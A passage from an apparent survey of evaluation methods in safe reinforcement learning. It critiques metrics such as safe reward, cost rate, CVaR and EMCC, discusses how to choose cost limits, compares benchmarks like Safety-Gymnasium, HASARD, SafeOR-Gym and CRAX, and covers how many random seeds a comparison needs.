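Here N is the number of episodes, and the last factor is 1 if episode i has no cost and 0 otherwise. Unlike separate averages of return and cost, this score counts only reward from safe episodes. On the swimming task, where the cost limit was zero, TRPO-Lagrangian scored 1.3, although its mean return was 21 and a third of its episodes were safe. The score would have been about 7 if safe and unsafe episodes had the same average return. Instead, the safe episodes must have returned about 4 on average and the unsafe ones about 29, so the robot earned nearly all of its reward in episodes where it broke the speed limit.

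B's safe reward is 0, the same as C's, because every episode of B has some cost. The score therefore can't distinguish a useful policy from an idle one if the useful policy always incurs a small cost. This happened when Wagner and colleagues raised the limit to 15 for some methods. On the swimming task, both TRPO-Lagrangian and RCPO then had a safe reward of 0.0, whatever their return. When the limit d is positive, a better version would set an episode's return to 0 only if its cost exceeds d. That version gives 18 for A, 20 for B and 0 for C.

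Neither version works properly when returns are negative, because replacing a negative return with 0 improves the average. In the task where Point pushes a box, the PID Lagrangian method had a mean return of −3.4 and completed 79% of episodes without violations. Its safe reward was −2.7. With the same return and no violations, its safe reward would have been −3.4, so the unsafe episodes raised its score by 0.7. Wagner and colleagues avoid the worst consequences by never marking a negative result as the best.

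That precaution isn't enough for tasks where all returns are negative. *SafeOR-Gym* (Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues, 2025) provides nine planning and scheduling tasks, including one in which an agent runs the generators of a power grid. The reward is minus the total operating cost, and a separate cost signal records violations such as overloaded transmission lines. A policy that overloads a line in every episode would have a safe reward of 0, which no safe policy could beat. Subtracting the return of a poor reference policy from every episode's return would reduce the problem, but only if safe episodes rarely do worse than that reference.

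Safe reward also multiplies two quantities that a reader may want to see separately, the share of episodes that are safe and the average return of those episodes. A policy that is always safe and averages 2 therefore scores the same as one that is safe half the time and averages 4 in its safe episodes. FOCOPS came first on the goal task with Point because its safe episodes, though a minority, returned about 6.5 on average.

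### Counting successes

In *CRAX*, a fast benchmark for simulated robots, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) report the percentage of environments in which an algorithm's final cost is below the limit. They also count wins, the environments in which the algorithm has the highest reward among the safe algorithms. A, B and C would all count as safe, so an algorithm that always produced idle policies would score 100%. Counting wins takes reward into account, but the result depends on which algorithms are compared, and a close second gets no credit. PPO-Lagrangian had the highest percentage of safe results but only two wins in 24 settings.

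A score that counts a task only if the return also exceeds a stated minimum would exclude C but still include A, because the cost test uses the mean. Counting episodes instead of tasks solves this. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) counts how many training episodes reach the goal and how many of those violate no constraint. If a return of 20 means reaching the goal, and a violation means an episode cost above 25, then in ten episodes A reaches the goal safely 9 times, B 10 times and C 0 times. These counts also stay comparable when a safe route is longer than an unsafe one and therefore changes the reward. But an episode that ends in a collision before reaching the goal is in neither count, so the difference between the counts doesn't measure total harm. The method also needs a task with a clear goal.

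Comparing safety only between results with similar returns also keeps idle policies from looking good. *Safe-Support Q-Learning* (2026) does this for a pole-balancing task by grouping results by return and comparing the rate of unsafe episodes within each group. In the group with a return of 20, A has 10% unsafe episodes and B has none, while C belongs to a different group. The comparison doesn't show how often a method reaches the high-return group, so a method with a few lucky episodes there could look excellent.

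### How averages over tasks hide failures

PPO-Lagrangian's results differ considerably between robots, so its overall normalised return of 0.24 does not describe its performance on each one.

| Robot | PPO-Lagrangian return | PPO-Lagrangian violation | CPO return | CPO violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point | 0.348 | 0.054 | 1.005 | 0.353 |
| Car | 0.373 | 0.004 | 0.794 | 0.361 |
| Doggo | 0.0 | 0.021 | 0.552 | 1.065 |

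With Doggo, PPO-Lagrangian nearly met the limit but earned no reward, much like policy C. Unconstrained PPO learned to walk with the same robot and earned high returns, so the robot was not the obstacle. CPO failed in the opposite way with Doggo, exceeding the limit by more than unconstrained PPO did, but its average violation of 0.593 obscures this.

The average also depends on the choice of tasks. Ray and colleagues recommend a smaller set of six environments for researchers with less computing power, and only one of the six uses Doggo. On this set, PPO-Lagrangian's return rises to 0.38 and CPO's to 1.02.

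Normalised violation can't be negative, so an unusually safe result on one task can't cancel a violation on another. Benchmarks for offline learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded episodes, often divide cost by the limit instead, as *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) does. The paper calls a policy safe on a task if this ratio is at most 1. Averaging the ratio over tasks would be misleading, since a cost of zero on one task and twice the limit on another give an average of 1.

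The Safety Gym formula has a different weakness because it divides by PPO's excess cost. If PPO has a cost of 26 on some task, a policy with a cost of 35 gets a normalised violation of 10, which alone would add 0.56 to an average over 18 tasks. If PPO meets the limit, the divisor drops to one millionth and the score becomes meaningless.

Normalised return has the problem that zero on a reward scale is arbitrary. The offline benchmarks avoid this by using the lowest and highest returns in the recorded data:

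(R − R_min)/(R_max − R_min)

However, a score of 0 now represents the worst recorded episode rather than an idle policy. If the recorded returns run from −10 to 30, C, which does nothing, scores 0.25. The best recorded episode may have been unsafe, so a score of 1 may be out of reach for any feasible policy. Safety Gym has the same problem with PPO's return, and nobody knows how close 0.24 is to the best a feasible policy could do.

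### What cost rate shows about training

Two methods can produce equally good policies but cause very different amounts of harm during training. Cost rate measures this harm directly across all of training, not only in separate tests. If episodes last 1,000 steps and the cost limit is 25 per episode, a cost rate of 0.025 or less means that the average cost per training episode was within the limit. Ray and colleagues prefer cost rate to total cost because it can be compared between runs of somewhat different lengths.

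They acknowledge that a run with large swings in cost can have the same cost rate as a steady one, and that averaging over a long run can hide early harm. The learner from the earlier example, whose first ten policies each cost 200 per episode and whose next ninety cost nothing, has a cost rate of 0.020. A learner that costs 24 in every episode looks worse, with a rate of 0.024, even though it never exceeds the limit.

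Tomilin and colleagues use cumulative violation, which counts only cost above the limit d. It is the average of max(0, C − d) over training, divided by d. It is 0.7 for the learner with ten bad policies and 0 for the steady one, which reverses their order. But it is 0 both for a learner whose cost stays at 24 and for one that never causes harm. Both measures also improve if training continues without further harm. After another 900 harmless policies, the first learner's cost rate would fall to 0.002 and its cumulative violation to 0.07, although the damage would be the same. Reporting the number of training steps alongside the cost rate lets readers calculate the total cost.

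In CRAX's experiments, four constrained methods ended within the limit on a task where a humanoid robot runs under a speed limit, but three of them had exceeded it during training. P3O's average excess was larger than the limit, which a table of final results would not show. P3O also learned faster than both Lagrangian methods on five of the eight tasks, so a measure of learning speed alone would have favoured it.

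Some measures exclude the most harmful part of training by design. *CSPO* reports the share of training rounds above the limit, but only counts rounds after the first 30%. The learner with ten bad policies out of a hundred would have a violation frequency of zero. The paper also measures recovery as the number of rounds a method takes to return to the limit after a violation, but this doesn't show how high the cost rose.

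OmniSafe's *Case Study* instead plots the distribution of episode costs over all of training, including the extremes. PPO-Lagrangian had large extremes on the four tasks shown, and PID control reduced them markedly. However, the plots omit data points more than three standard deviations from the mean. If a policy has the same high cost in fewer than 10% of episodes and no cost in the rest, this filter removes all the bad episodes. A policy slightly safer than A would therefore appear to have no cost.

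### Tail cost and runs of unsafe steps

*SHAPO* (Mani, Pequignot and colleagues, 2026) sets two aims for safe exploration beyond a feasible final policy: low total cost during training and few episodes with very high cost. CVaR measures the second and reveals A's bad episode, but it needs to be reported with a measure of return because C always has the best CVaR.

The ratio of CVaR to mean cost shows how evenly cost is spread across episodes. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024) reports both, with CVaR taken as the mean cost over the worst half of test episodes, so the ratio can be at most 2. On the goal task, CPO had a mean cost of 42.6 and a CVaR of 85.2, so all of its cost fell in the worst half. On a task where the robot circles inside a boundary, SAC-Lag, an off-policy Lagrangian method, had a mean of 182 and a CVaR of 202. Its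 cost was spread fairly evenly, and even the better half of its episodes averaged about 162, far above the limit of 25. These figures come from only ten test episodes for each of three seeds.

Eckel and colleagues also want to separate brief contact with a forbidden area from a long stay inside it. They argue that a long stay does more harm and teaches the agent less about where the boundary lies. Their measure, expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC), works as follows:

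1. For each training episode, find the longest run of consecutive unsafe steps and divide it by the length of the episode.
2. Take the highest of these values in each batch of episodes.
3. Average the results over a third of training, or over the worst tenth of batches in that third.

In one version of a simple navigation task, CPO and an algorithm called WCSAC both had a cost rate of 0.11. In the last third of training, CPO's EMCC was 0.20 and WCSAC's was 0.50, so WCSAC's worst episodes included much longer stays in the forbidden area. Yet WCSAC's final policy had almost no cost, while CPO's exceeded the limit.

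Dividing by episode length helps when episodes can end early. A hopping robot that falls after 50 steps, 40 of them above the speed limit, has a cost of 40. A robot that hops for 1,000 steps and breaks the limit in 60 has a cost of 60, although it is much safer per step. Early in training on the hopping task, TRPO-Lagrangian had lower costs per episode than SAC-LB, but its episodes were much shorter. Its EMCC was 0.85, compared with 0.76 for SAC-LB.

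A low EMCC doesn't show that a policy is safe. On three versions of the navigation task, TRPO-Lagrangian learned to drive straight through the forbidden area, spending about nine steps there per episode although the limit was five. Because this route was short, TRPO-Lagrangian had the lowest EMCC of all methods late in training. Eckel and colleagues therefore recommend reading EMCC together with average cost. Splitting up unsafe steps also lowers the score. If A's 200 unsafe steps alternated with safe ones, its longest unsafe run would be one step, while B's could be 24.

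The measure also depends on the number of episodes in a batch. Suppose that in one of every hundred episodes, a policy spends 200 consecutive steps out of 1,000 in a dangerous area. Its EMCC, averaged over the worst tenth of batches, is about 0.19 with ten episodes per batch and 0.02 with one. Eckel and colleagues used at least ten episodes per batch for TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO but one for the off-policy methods, so differences between these two groups partly reflect batch size.

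### The smallest useful set of numbers

Four numbers per task are enough to judge a final policy on both reward and constraint satisfaction. The table lists them for policies A, B and C, and for D, the policy from an earlier example that does nothing in half of its episodes and earns a reward of 40 at a cost of 48 in the rest.

| Measure | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean return (idle policy: 0) | 20 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
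| Mean cost (limit: 25) | 20 | 24 | 0 | 24 |
| Mean cost of the worst tenth of episodes | 200 | 24 | 0 | 48 |
| Episodes with a return of at least 10 and a cost of at most 25 | 90% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Mean cost is necessary because the standard constraint limits it. The share of successful episodes distinguishes B from D, which have the same mean return and mean cost. The worst tenth shows how severe the failures are. The share of successes can't show this, because a policy whose bad episodes had a cost of 26 would have the same share as A. Mean return shows how far a policy exceeds the minimum return for success. Researchers should set that minimum before the experiments and report the returns of the idle and unconstrained policies, so that readers can judge how good a return of 20 is. The same table works for a zero-cost constraint, with the limit set to 0.

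If violations during training do real damage, evaluation also requires the cost rate, reported with the number of training steps, and the highest average cost in any batch. The learner with ten bad policies has the same cost rate as one with a constant cost of 20 per episode, but its highest batch average is 200 instead of 20. For the 18 Safety Gym environments, this makes 108 numbers per method, which fit in an appendix table to supplement any averages in the main text.

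## Choosing tasks and cost limits for a benchmark

We learn little about an algorithm, even from good scores, if the task is too easy, impossible or always the same. The robot in the earlier example can take a shortcut that reaches 20 goals with 10 unsafe steps or a detour that reaches 15 goals with none. Under a limit of 12 unsafe steps, an algorithm that ignores cost takes the shortcut and passes. If a wall blocks the detour and the limit is zero, the best feasible policy is to stand still. If the floor never changes, the robot can succeed by memorising one route without learning to recognise hazards.

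### What a task needs and how to check it

A benchmark task's cost limit should be low enough that an unconstrained learner exceeds it by more than the variation between training runs. To check this, researchers can train an ordinary algorithm on reward alone and measure its cost. In *Safety-Gymnasium*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) report PPO's cost on 26 single-robot tasks with a limit of 25, and PPO exceeded the limit on all of them. Its cost was 1.3 times the limit when the four-legged Doggo robot pushed a box, and 38 times the limit when a humanoid ran under a speed limit. Tessler and colleagues' Walker2d experiment fails this check because the robot met its torque limit even when trained without a penalty.

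The unconstrained learner also has to learn the task well, or its return will be a poor estimate of how much reward is available. On PointPush1, the constrained method RCPO stayed within the cost limit and earned 5.3 times PPO's return. Since PPO had no constraint to satisfy, it must have learned the task badly.

Each task needs a feasible policy with non-trivial reward, and one example is enough to prove that such a policy exists. Ramanujam and colleagues use Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, to compute the best possible return on their planning tasks with every constraint enforced. For *HASARD*, a benchmark built on the video game Doom, Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy (2025) had a human play ten episodes of each task at each difficulty level. The human's average cost was within the limit in 17 of 18 settings. The exception was the easiest level of Remedy Rush, where the player collects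 health items and avoids harmful ones, and the human's average cost was 5.65 against a limit of 5. Yu and colleagues later met that limit with 77% of unconstrained PPO's return, so a good feasible policy exists for that level too.

Failing to find a policy that meets the cost limit and earns a high return does not prove that none exists. On Ji and colleagues' five button-pressing tasks, no constrained method that met the limit earned more than 10% of PPO's return. Policies that meet the limit may be unable to earn much more on these tasks, or the methods may be too weak to find the ones that can.

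Layouts have to vary so that the agent can't memorise a route. HASARD starts each episode from a random configuration. Researchers can check for memorisation by testing a policy on layouts not used in training. They can also record the actions from one successful episode and replay them in others without using any observations. If the replay scores well, the task doesn't require the agent to use its observations. Most tasks in SafeOR-Gym, Ramanujam and colleagues' benchmark, would fail this replay test because they are deterministic, so one good schedule works every time. But a solver can compute the exact optimum only because the tasks are deterministic. In a variant where machines fail at random, the solver gives only an upper bound, because its input includes all the failures in advance.

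A benchmark should have several levels of difficulty, so that it can distinguish between weak methods now and still be useful for comparing stronger ones later. Higher levels in HASARD change settings such as target speed and also add new features. In one task, the agent collects items while avoiding lava. The platforms stay still at level 1, change position at level 2, and also move up and down at level 3.

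Running both a constrained and an unconstrained method on every level shows whether the constraint itself becomes harder. The table gives returns for Precipice Plunge, in which the agent must climb down a cave without hurting itself. PPO with PID control kept its cost close to or below the limit of 50.

| Level | Unconstrained PPO | PPO with PID | PID's share of PPO's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 243 | 232 | 95% |
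| 2 | 325 | 162 | 50% |
| 3 | 487 | 54 | 11% |

The unconstrained return rises, so higher levels offer more reward, but an agent that stays within the cost limit can get much less of it. Part of this drop may come from poor training. On level 3 of Remedy Rush, an agent trained only on that level earned 6.7, while an agent that worked up through all three levels in the same number of steps earned 18.8. Both stayed within the limit.

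### Measuring the frontier

A task can pass these checks at one limit and fail them at another. Researchers could tell which limits are informative from the return-cost frontier, but they rarely know it. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues estimated it for eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025, revised March 2026). In four of the tasks, the Point robot circles inside a boundary, reaches goals, presses buttons or pushes a box. In the others, a hopping, two-legged or four-legged robot moves forward under a speed limit.

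For each task, Spoor and colleagues trained PPO with 25 fixed values of the multiplier λ, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale from 0.1 to 10. They used ten seeds per value and 35 million steps per run, for 2,000 runs in total. Each point on the curve shows the average return and cost for one value of λ over the last 5% of training. They also rescaled the cost gradient using Stooke and colleagues' method, so that λ = 1 gives return and cost equal weight on every task.

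The curves have very different shapes. On PointCircle1, return falls steeply as cost drops below about 20, but hardly changes above that. On PointButton1, the curve is nearly straight. For the hopping robot, the curve is steep up to a cost of about 25, flatter up to about 300, and then steep again.

This last shape can't be the true frontier, because mixing a low-cost and a high-cost policy would yield more reward than the policies in between at the same average cost. The measured curve is therefore a lower bound that depends on the policies PPO learned, and smoothing may have distorted it. In a preliminary test on PointCircle1, the off-policy algorithm SAC produced a different and generally worse curve. A limit that looks very restrictive for one algorithm may be less restrictive for another.

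Spoor and colleagues describe the speed-limit tasks as more restrictive than the navigation tasks because their curves are generally steeper. They acknowledge that the curves are steeper because the tasks differ in the scale of return and cost. Multiplying every reward by ten would make a curve ten times as steep without changing the best policy at any cost limit, so slopes can be compared only within a task.

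### Two update rules at two limits

In a second experiment, Spoor and colleagues compared the gradient and PID rules for updating λ, again with ten seeds. The cost limits were 10 and 25 for the navigation tasks, and 25 and 400 for the speed-limit tasks. The table shows mean return on the navigation tasks, with mean cost in brackets.

| Task | Gradient, limit 10 | PID, limit 10 | Gradient, limit 25 | PID, limit 25 |
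|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointCircle1 | 42.4 (9.6) | 41.3 (4.1) | 41.8 (19.9) | 46.1 (23.4) |
| PointGoal1 | 6.6 (9.1) | 22.3 (27.5) | 22.8 (25.5) | 24.7 (30.8) |
| PointButton1 | 0.5 (7.8) | 3.8 (15.6) | 5.6 (26.7) | 5.4 (24.9) |
| PointPush1 | 0.6 (8.9) | 2.0 (10.7) | 4.4 (25.4) | 5.5 (20.4) |

If only feasible results count, the gradient rule wins on all four tasks at a limit of 10. At a limit of 25, PID wins on three tasks, and neither rule is feasible on the fourth, PointGoal1, where the gradient rule exceeds the limit by half a unit of cost. A researcher who tested only one of these limits would therefore reach opposite conclusions about which rule is better, depending on the limit chosen.

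On PointGoal1, tightening the cost limit from 25 to 10 cuts the gradient rule's return from 22.8 to 6.6. PID still returns 22.3, but only with a cost of 27.5, nearly three times the limit. Its policies for a limit of 10 have similar return and cost to the gradient rule's policies for a limit of 25.

The settings probably explain much of PID's failure here. According to the sweep, the right multiplier for PointGoal1 is about 2.3 at a limit of 25 and 4.7 at a limit of 10. Both rules start at λ = 1, but PID multiplied the accumulated excess cost by only 0.0001, while the gradient rule had a learning rate of 0.035. To raise λ to 4.7, PID needs an accumulated excess of about 37,000, or an average of 21 in each of the 1,750 updates. Its cost was still 17.5 above the limit at the end of training, which suggests that λ was still too low.

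In tests by Spoor and colleagues, plain gradient updates met the cost limit in 12 of 16 combinations of task and limit, and PID met it in 9. They tested only one set of PID coefficients, without a derivative term, and list this as a limitation. Their results therefore give limited support to the claim by Zhang, Yang and colleagues that PID often fails to beat plain gradient updates.

The study also tested the best fixed multiplier from the sweep. Even with 250 runs per task, the sweep did not find a reliable fixed penalty, and the best multiplier met the limit in only 9 of the 16 combinations. On PointCircle1 with a limit of 25, its average cost was 4.75, far below the limit, which Spoor and colleagues attribute to smoothing of the curve. With the four-legged Ant and a limit of 25, its average return was −2,602, compared with more than 3,300 for both adaptive rules.

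### Why results at one limit don't carry over

How much return is lost under a tighter cost limit depends on the frontier between return and cost over the range between the two limits. Tightening the limit from 25 to 10 reduced the gradient rule's return by 71% on PointGoal1 but did not reduce it on PointCircle1. A robot that may take 25 unsafe steps can cut across the edges of hazards, while one that may take 10 has to go around most of them. An algorithm that learns the first behaviour well may learn the second badly.

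The right multiplier also changes with the limit, so a learning rate that works at one limit may be too slow at another. Estimation errors matter more when the limit is tight, since an error of 3 units is 12% of a limit of 25 but 30% of a limit of 10.

A looser limit also doesn't guarantee a better result. When the limit on the Ant task was raised from 25 to 400, the gradient rule's return fell from 3,387 to 2,727 and PID's fell from 3,332 to 2,204. The best achievable return can't fall as the limit rises, so the learners must have done worse, and their returns at the looser limit varied greatly between seeds. On the hopping robot task, the gradient rule's return was 1,683 at both limits, although its cost rose from 25 to 358.

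Spoor and colleagues recommend testing at several limits, with at least one where the curve is steep and one where it is flatter. They suggest, for example, 15 and 40 for PointGoal1, 50 and 150 for PointButton1, and 10 and 50 for PointPush1. Some of the looser limits may hardly constrain the agent, since unconstrained PPO had a cost of about 152 on PointButton1 and 58 on PointPush1 in Ji and colleagues' results. These costs come from different training runs, so researchers should measure the unconstrained cost with their own code before adopting a recommended limit.

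### The dispute over a limit of 25

Ray and colleagues set a cost limit of 25 in 2019, and many later papers kept it. A shared limit lets readers compare papers without repeating the experiments, and it prevents researchers from choosing the limit that favours their own method. The exact limit may seem unimportant if the aim is only to test whether an algorithm can keep cost at a specified level.

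Spoor and colleagues object that researchers often pick a limit arbitrarily, without considering how restrictive it is. Wagner and colleagues make the more basic objection that a positive limit permits harm where no harm is acceptable. In a navigation task with 1,000 steps, a limit of 25 lets the robot spend 2.5% of its time in unsafe contact. The robots are simulated, so no real safety requirement determines the limit.

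Using the same limit also doesn't make tasks equally strict. To meet a limit of 25, an algorithm must cut PPO's cost by 24% on Doggo's pushing task but by 97% on the humanoid's running task. Ramanujam and colleagues also use 25 for planning problems, although cost partly counts inventories outside their permitted range in one task and grows with the size of an imbalance on a power grid in another.

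Tomilin and colleagues argue that the right cost limit depends on the application, since a car among unpredictable pedestrians can't be perfectly safe, while control of a nuclear reactor leaves no margin for error. They chose HASARD's default limits by experiment, to be challenging but leave some room for mistakes, and made them adjustable. In their tests of PPO-Lagrangian, tighter limits reduced reward, but on some tasks the change in reward was out of proportion to the change in the limit.

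They also provide a version with a limit of zero, in which a violation ends the episode or destroys most of the agent's progress. Under this limit, PPO-Lagrangian earned almost no reward on five of the six tasks at level 1, largely because it learned to do nothing. It succeeded only at climbing down the cave. A zero limit is the right test for a claim that an agent avoids all harm, but it can't distinguish between current methods if they all learn to do nothing.

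A cost limit of 25 is best justified for comparing results with older papers on the same task. Results at that limit don't establish that a policy is safe or that an algorithm works at other limits. Also reporting results at zero and at a limit on the steep part of the measured curve would address both objections while keeping the comparison.

### What four benchmarks test

Safety-Gymnasium extends Ray and colleagues' Safety Gym with more robots and tasks, including some with several agents or camera input. GUARD, from Zhao and colleagues, adds robot arms, a drone, and tasks such as chasing moving targets or keeping them out of a protected area. The table compares the main settings of the four benchmarks.

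| Benchmark | Main tasks | Cost limit | Reference for reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-Gymnasium | Navigation among hazards, running under a speed limit | 25 | Unconstrained PPO |
| GUARD | Reaching, pushing, chasing and defending with many types of robot | 0 | Unconstrained TRPO |
| HASARD | Six video-game tasks with camera images | 5 or 50, with a zero-limit version | Unconstrained PPO and a human |
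| SafeOR-Gym | Planning for factories, supply chains and power grids | 25 | Optimum from a solver |

In Safety-Gymnasium, speed-limit tasks are a much easier test than navigation tasks. Ji and colleagues report results for eight constrained methods. Average costs were within the limit in 44 of 48 cases on the six speed-limit tasks, compared with 73 of 160 on the 20 navigation tasks. On the speed-limit tasks, PPO-Lagrangian reduced PPO's cost by 98% and its reward by 45%. The methods also had similar returns on these tasks, so success on them is weak evidence that an algorithm can handle hazards that move or appear in new places.

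Zhao and colleagues found that CPO, PCPO and Lagrangian methods have difficulty reaching zero cost in GUARD's 72 settings, even when zero is the target. Harder hazards also made the methods easier to tell apart. The gap in cost between TRPO-Lagrangian and a method with a logarithmic barrier widened when eight fixed hazards were replaced with eight "ghosts" that slowly pursue the robot.

Zhao and colleagues also report that most algorithms behaved more safely with the harder hazards, but this may result from how they score safety. They divide each algorithm's cost by the cost of unconstrained TRPO, which also rises when the hazards are harder. If a method's cost goes from 10 to 15 while TRPO's goes from 50 to 100, the score improves from 0.2 to 0.15 although the robot does more harm.

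Their paper is also inconsistent about which methods are safest. In its overview, methods that correct individual actions reduce cost the most, but in a later comparison of four settings they rank last and Lagrangian methods rank first. The choice of robot may explain part of this difference, since a safety layer with a linear model of cost worked well for the drone and a three-joint arm but failed with the four-legged Ant.

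On HASARD, a human still outperforms the algorithms in most settings. Tomilin and colleagues found that PPO with PID control, their strongest method, was comparable to the human on only one of the six tasks, shooting targets without hitting bystanders. In 2026, Yu and colleagues' method exceeded the human's average reward in 6 of the 18 settings and met the cost limit in all 18. On the hardest level of Armament Burden, where the agent delivers weapons without carrying too much, its reward was 2.9, compared with the human's 9.0. None of the methods Tomilin and colleagues tested learned to discard heavy weapons far from the delivery zone, perhaps because discarding them brings no immediate reward. The human baseline is only a rough reference because it averages only ten episodes per setting and the player had more controls than the algorithms.

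SafeOR-Gym shows that algorithms also struggle when decisions combine discrete choices and continuous quantities. Ramanujam and colleagues count a task as solved if an algorithm comes within 35% of the optimal reward at a cost below 25. None of the eight algorithms they tested solved the blending task or the two production-scheduling tasks, while at least one solved each of the inventory, maintenance and power-grid tasks in the main results. They suggest that a small change in an action can make a production step infeasible, which gives gradient methods little guidance.

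They also rank algorithms without fixing a single penalty weight. They first remove every algorithm that another beats on both reward and violation, then score the rest by αR − (1 − α)C for 101 values of α between 0 and 1, where R is reward and C is violation, both scaled from 0 to 1. The algorithm that scores highest for the most values of α ranks first. This method avoids an arbitrary choice of weight, but it treats all weights as equally reasonable and doesn't require the winner to meet the cost limit. TRPO-Lagrangian remained after the first step in seven environments but met the limit in only five.

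### Scoring policies trained on fixed data

DSRL, a 2023 benchmark, covers offline learning from recorded episodes of simulated robots and driving. Researchers run the trained policy in the simulator and, as is usual in offline learning, scale its return between the task's lowest and highest returns and divide its cost by the limit. A policy counts as safe if the resulting cost score is at most 1.

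DSRL tests each method at three cost limits per task, so the results depend less on any one limit, but its summary averages the three results. Suppose a method has a cost of 30 at each of the limits 20, 40 and 80. Its cost scores are 1.5, 0.75 and 0.375, which average 0.875, so the method counts as safe even though it exceeds the tightest limit by 50%. Reporting the result for each limit separately would show the violation.

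In offline learning, the choice of cost limit also depends on the data, because the agent can't try new actions to discover a feasible policy, even if one exists in the simulator. If every rewarding episode in the data has a cost of at least 30, a limit of 10 mainly tests whether the method can combine safe parts of different episodes or generalise beyond them. Plotting the return and cost of every recorded episode before choosing the limits shows what each limit would test.

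## Comparing algorithms: seeds, tuning and test episodes

Even on a well-chosen task with a sensible limit, the worse of two algorithms can get better results. Training is partly random, so the same algorithm produces good and bad policies from different seeds. Results also depend on settings that researchers choose before training, such as the learning rate, and a setting that suits one algorithm may worsen another's results. Measuring these effects takes hundreds of training runs, which are slow in most simulators.

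Tomilin and colleagues designed CRAX to make such studies practical by running both the simulation and the learning on a graphics processor. On three tasks that also exist in Safety-Gymnasium, CRAX's top speed was 25 to 180 times Safety-Gymnasium's. The full CRAX evaluation takes two weeks on one processor, and they estimate that an equivalent one in Safety-Gymnasium would take close to a year.

### Wins and safe results in CRAX

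CRAX has eight tasks. In three of them, a small robot reaches goals, pushes a block or circles inside a boundary. In two, a humanoid runs under a speed limit or moves forward under a low ceiling. In the other three, a two-legged robot steps around hazards, a robot arm reaches for targets, and a six-legged robot walks while keeping certain feet off the ground. Each task has three levels. For example, the six-legged robot must keep two feet up at level 1, three at level 2 and four at level 3.

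Tomilin and colleagues trained plain PPO and seven methods that take cost into account, using 500 million steps and ten seeds for each of the 24 settings. They report the final policy's average return and cost over 128 test episodes and call a result safe if the average cost is below 25. The safe method with the highest return wins the setting. The last column of the table is a recount from their results that also treats costs of up to 26 as safe.

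| Method | Safe settings (of 24) | Wins | Wins if costs up to 26 are safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| PPO with a fixed penalty | 12 | 1 | 1 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 23 | 2 | 1 |
| PPO with PID control | 19 | 1 | 1 |
| PPO with Sauté's cost budget | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| P3O | 17 | 8 | 8 |
| FOCOPS | 20 | 6 | 5 |
| CRPO | 14 | 3 | 5 |

PPO-Lagrangian was safe in 96% of settings but won only two, while P3O was safe in 71% and won eight. These percentages overstate the difference in safety, because PPO-Lagrangian's one unsafe result had a cost of 25.3 and P3O's seven had costs between 25.2 and 29.0. On level 1 of Point Goal, FOCOPS had the highest return, 37.2, but its cost of 25.1 was over the limit, so PPO-Lagrangian won with a return of 34.3 and a cost of 24.9. Allowing one more unit of cost would change the winner in three settings.

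Plain PPO's two wins came on level 1 of the low-ceiling task and level 2 of the hazard path. It ignores cost, but its average costs there, 20.2 and 21.8, were still within the limit, so these settings only test how well a method learns the task. The same is true of level 1 of the hazard path, which P3O won with a higher return than plain PPO. P3O also won the hardest level of the six-legged task, but its return was only 0.1, compared with 0.0 for the other safe methods and 15.6 for plain PPO. Without these four settings, P3O and FOCOPS have six wins each.

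Some of FOCOPS's safe policies hardly do the task. On all three levels of the humanoid speed-limit task, its policies were safe but earned less than a tenth of PPO-Lagrangian's return.

### Learning from camera images

In the main experiments, the robots receive numerical readings such as joint positions and distances to hazards. Tomilin and colleagues also trained PPO, PPO-Lagrangian, P3O and FOCOPS on 64-by-64-pixel images from a camera either on the robot or outside it. On five of the eight tasks, none of the four learned anything useful from images, even at level 1. Plain PPO, which ignores constraints, also failed, so the difficulty on those tasks is learning from images. The results there do not show how well the methods handle constraints.

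On the other three tasks, every method earned less return with images from the robot's own camera than with numerical readings, and even less with images from the outside camera. No method learned to push the block from the outside camera's images. Images also increased the variation between seeds and made the cost limit harder to meet, and the constrained methods did not reliably stay within it.

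### How many seeds a comparison needs

If researchers repeated an experiment many times and calculated a 95% confidence interval for the average each time, 95% of the intervals would contain the true average. For CRAX, Tomilin and colleagues trained every method with 20 seeds on the eight level-1 tasks and calculated how the interval narrows with more seeds. On average, it extended about 90% of the mean to either side with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. At those widths, a mean return of 50 would have an interval of about 5 to 95 with two seeds and 39 to 61 with five.

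On most tasks, using more than five seeds narrowed the intervals only slightly. The hardest tasks still had intervals of about 30% at 20 seeds, because some runs never learned a useful policy. A narrow interval from a few seeds can be wrong. On two tasks, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20, because the first three runs happened to agree.

Five seeds may be enough to describe one algorithm on an easy task, but ranking similar algorithms takes many more. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, explain how the number of seeds determines the risk of seeing a difference that doesn't exist or missing one that does. A common rule of thumb sets the first risk at 5% and the second at 20%, and requires about 16(s/D)² seeds per algorithm, where D is the true difference in average return and s is the standard deviation between seeds. On PointGoal1 with a limit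 of 25, Spoor and colleagues measured returns of 23.8 for a fixed multiplier and 22.8 for gradient updates, with standard deviations of 0.9 and 1.9. They used ten seeds per method, but reliably detecting a true difference of this size would take about 36.

Ranking algorithms across a whole benchmark is harder still. Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position: Benchmarking is Limited in Reinforcement Learning Research*, ran eight algorithms on 14 simple tasks about 334,000 times each, which gave them nearly exact averages. They then drew small samples from these runs to see how often the usual confidence intervals missed the true values. They concluded that the intervals are trustworthy only with at least 100 seeds per algorithm and task, while many highly cited papers use one, three or five. Because that many runs often take more computing power than researchers have, they recommend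 supplementing benchmarks with controlled experiments on why an algorithm works, which need less.

More seeds don't make up for a narrow choice of tasks. In *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) compared ten algorithms that learn from recorded data, on tasks without constraints. When they ranked the algorithms on ten datasets chosen at random from 57, the winner differed from the overall winner 25% of the time. With 20 datasets, it still differed 15% of the time.

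### How tuning changes the ranking

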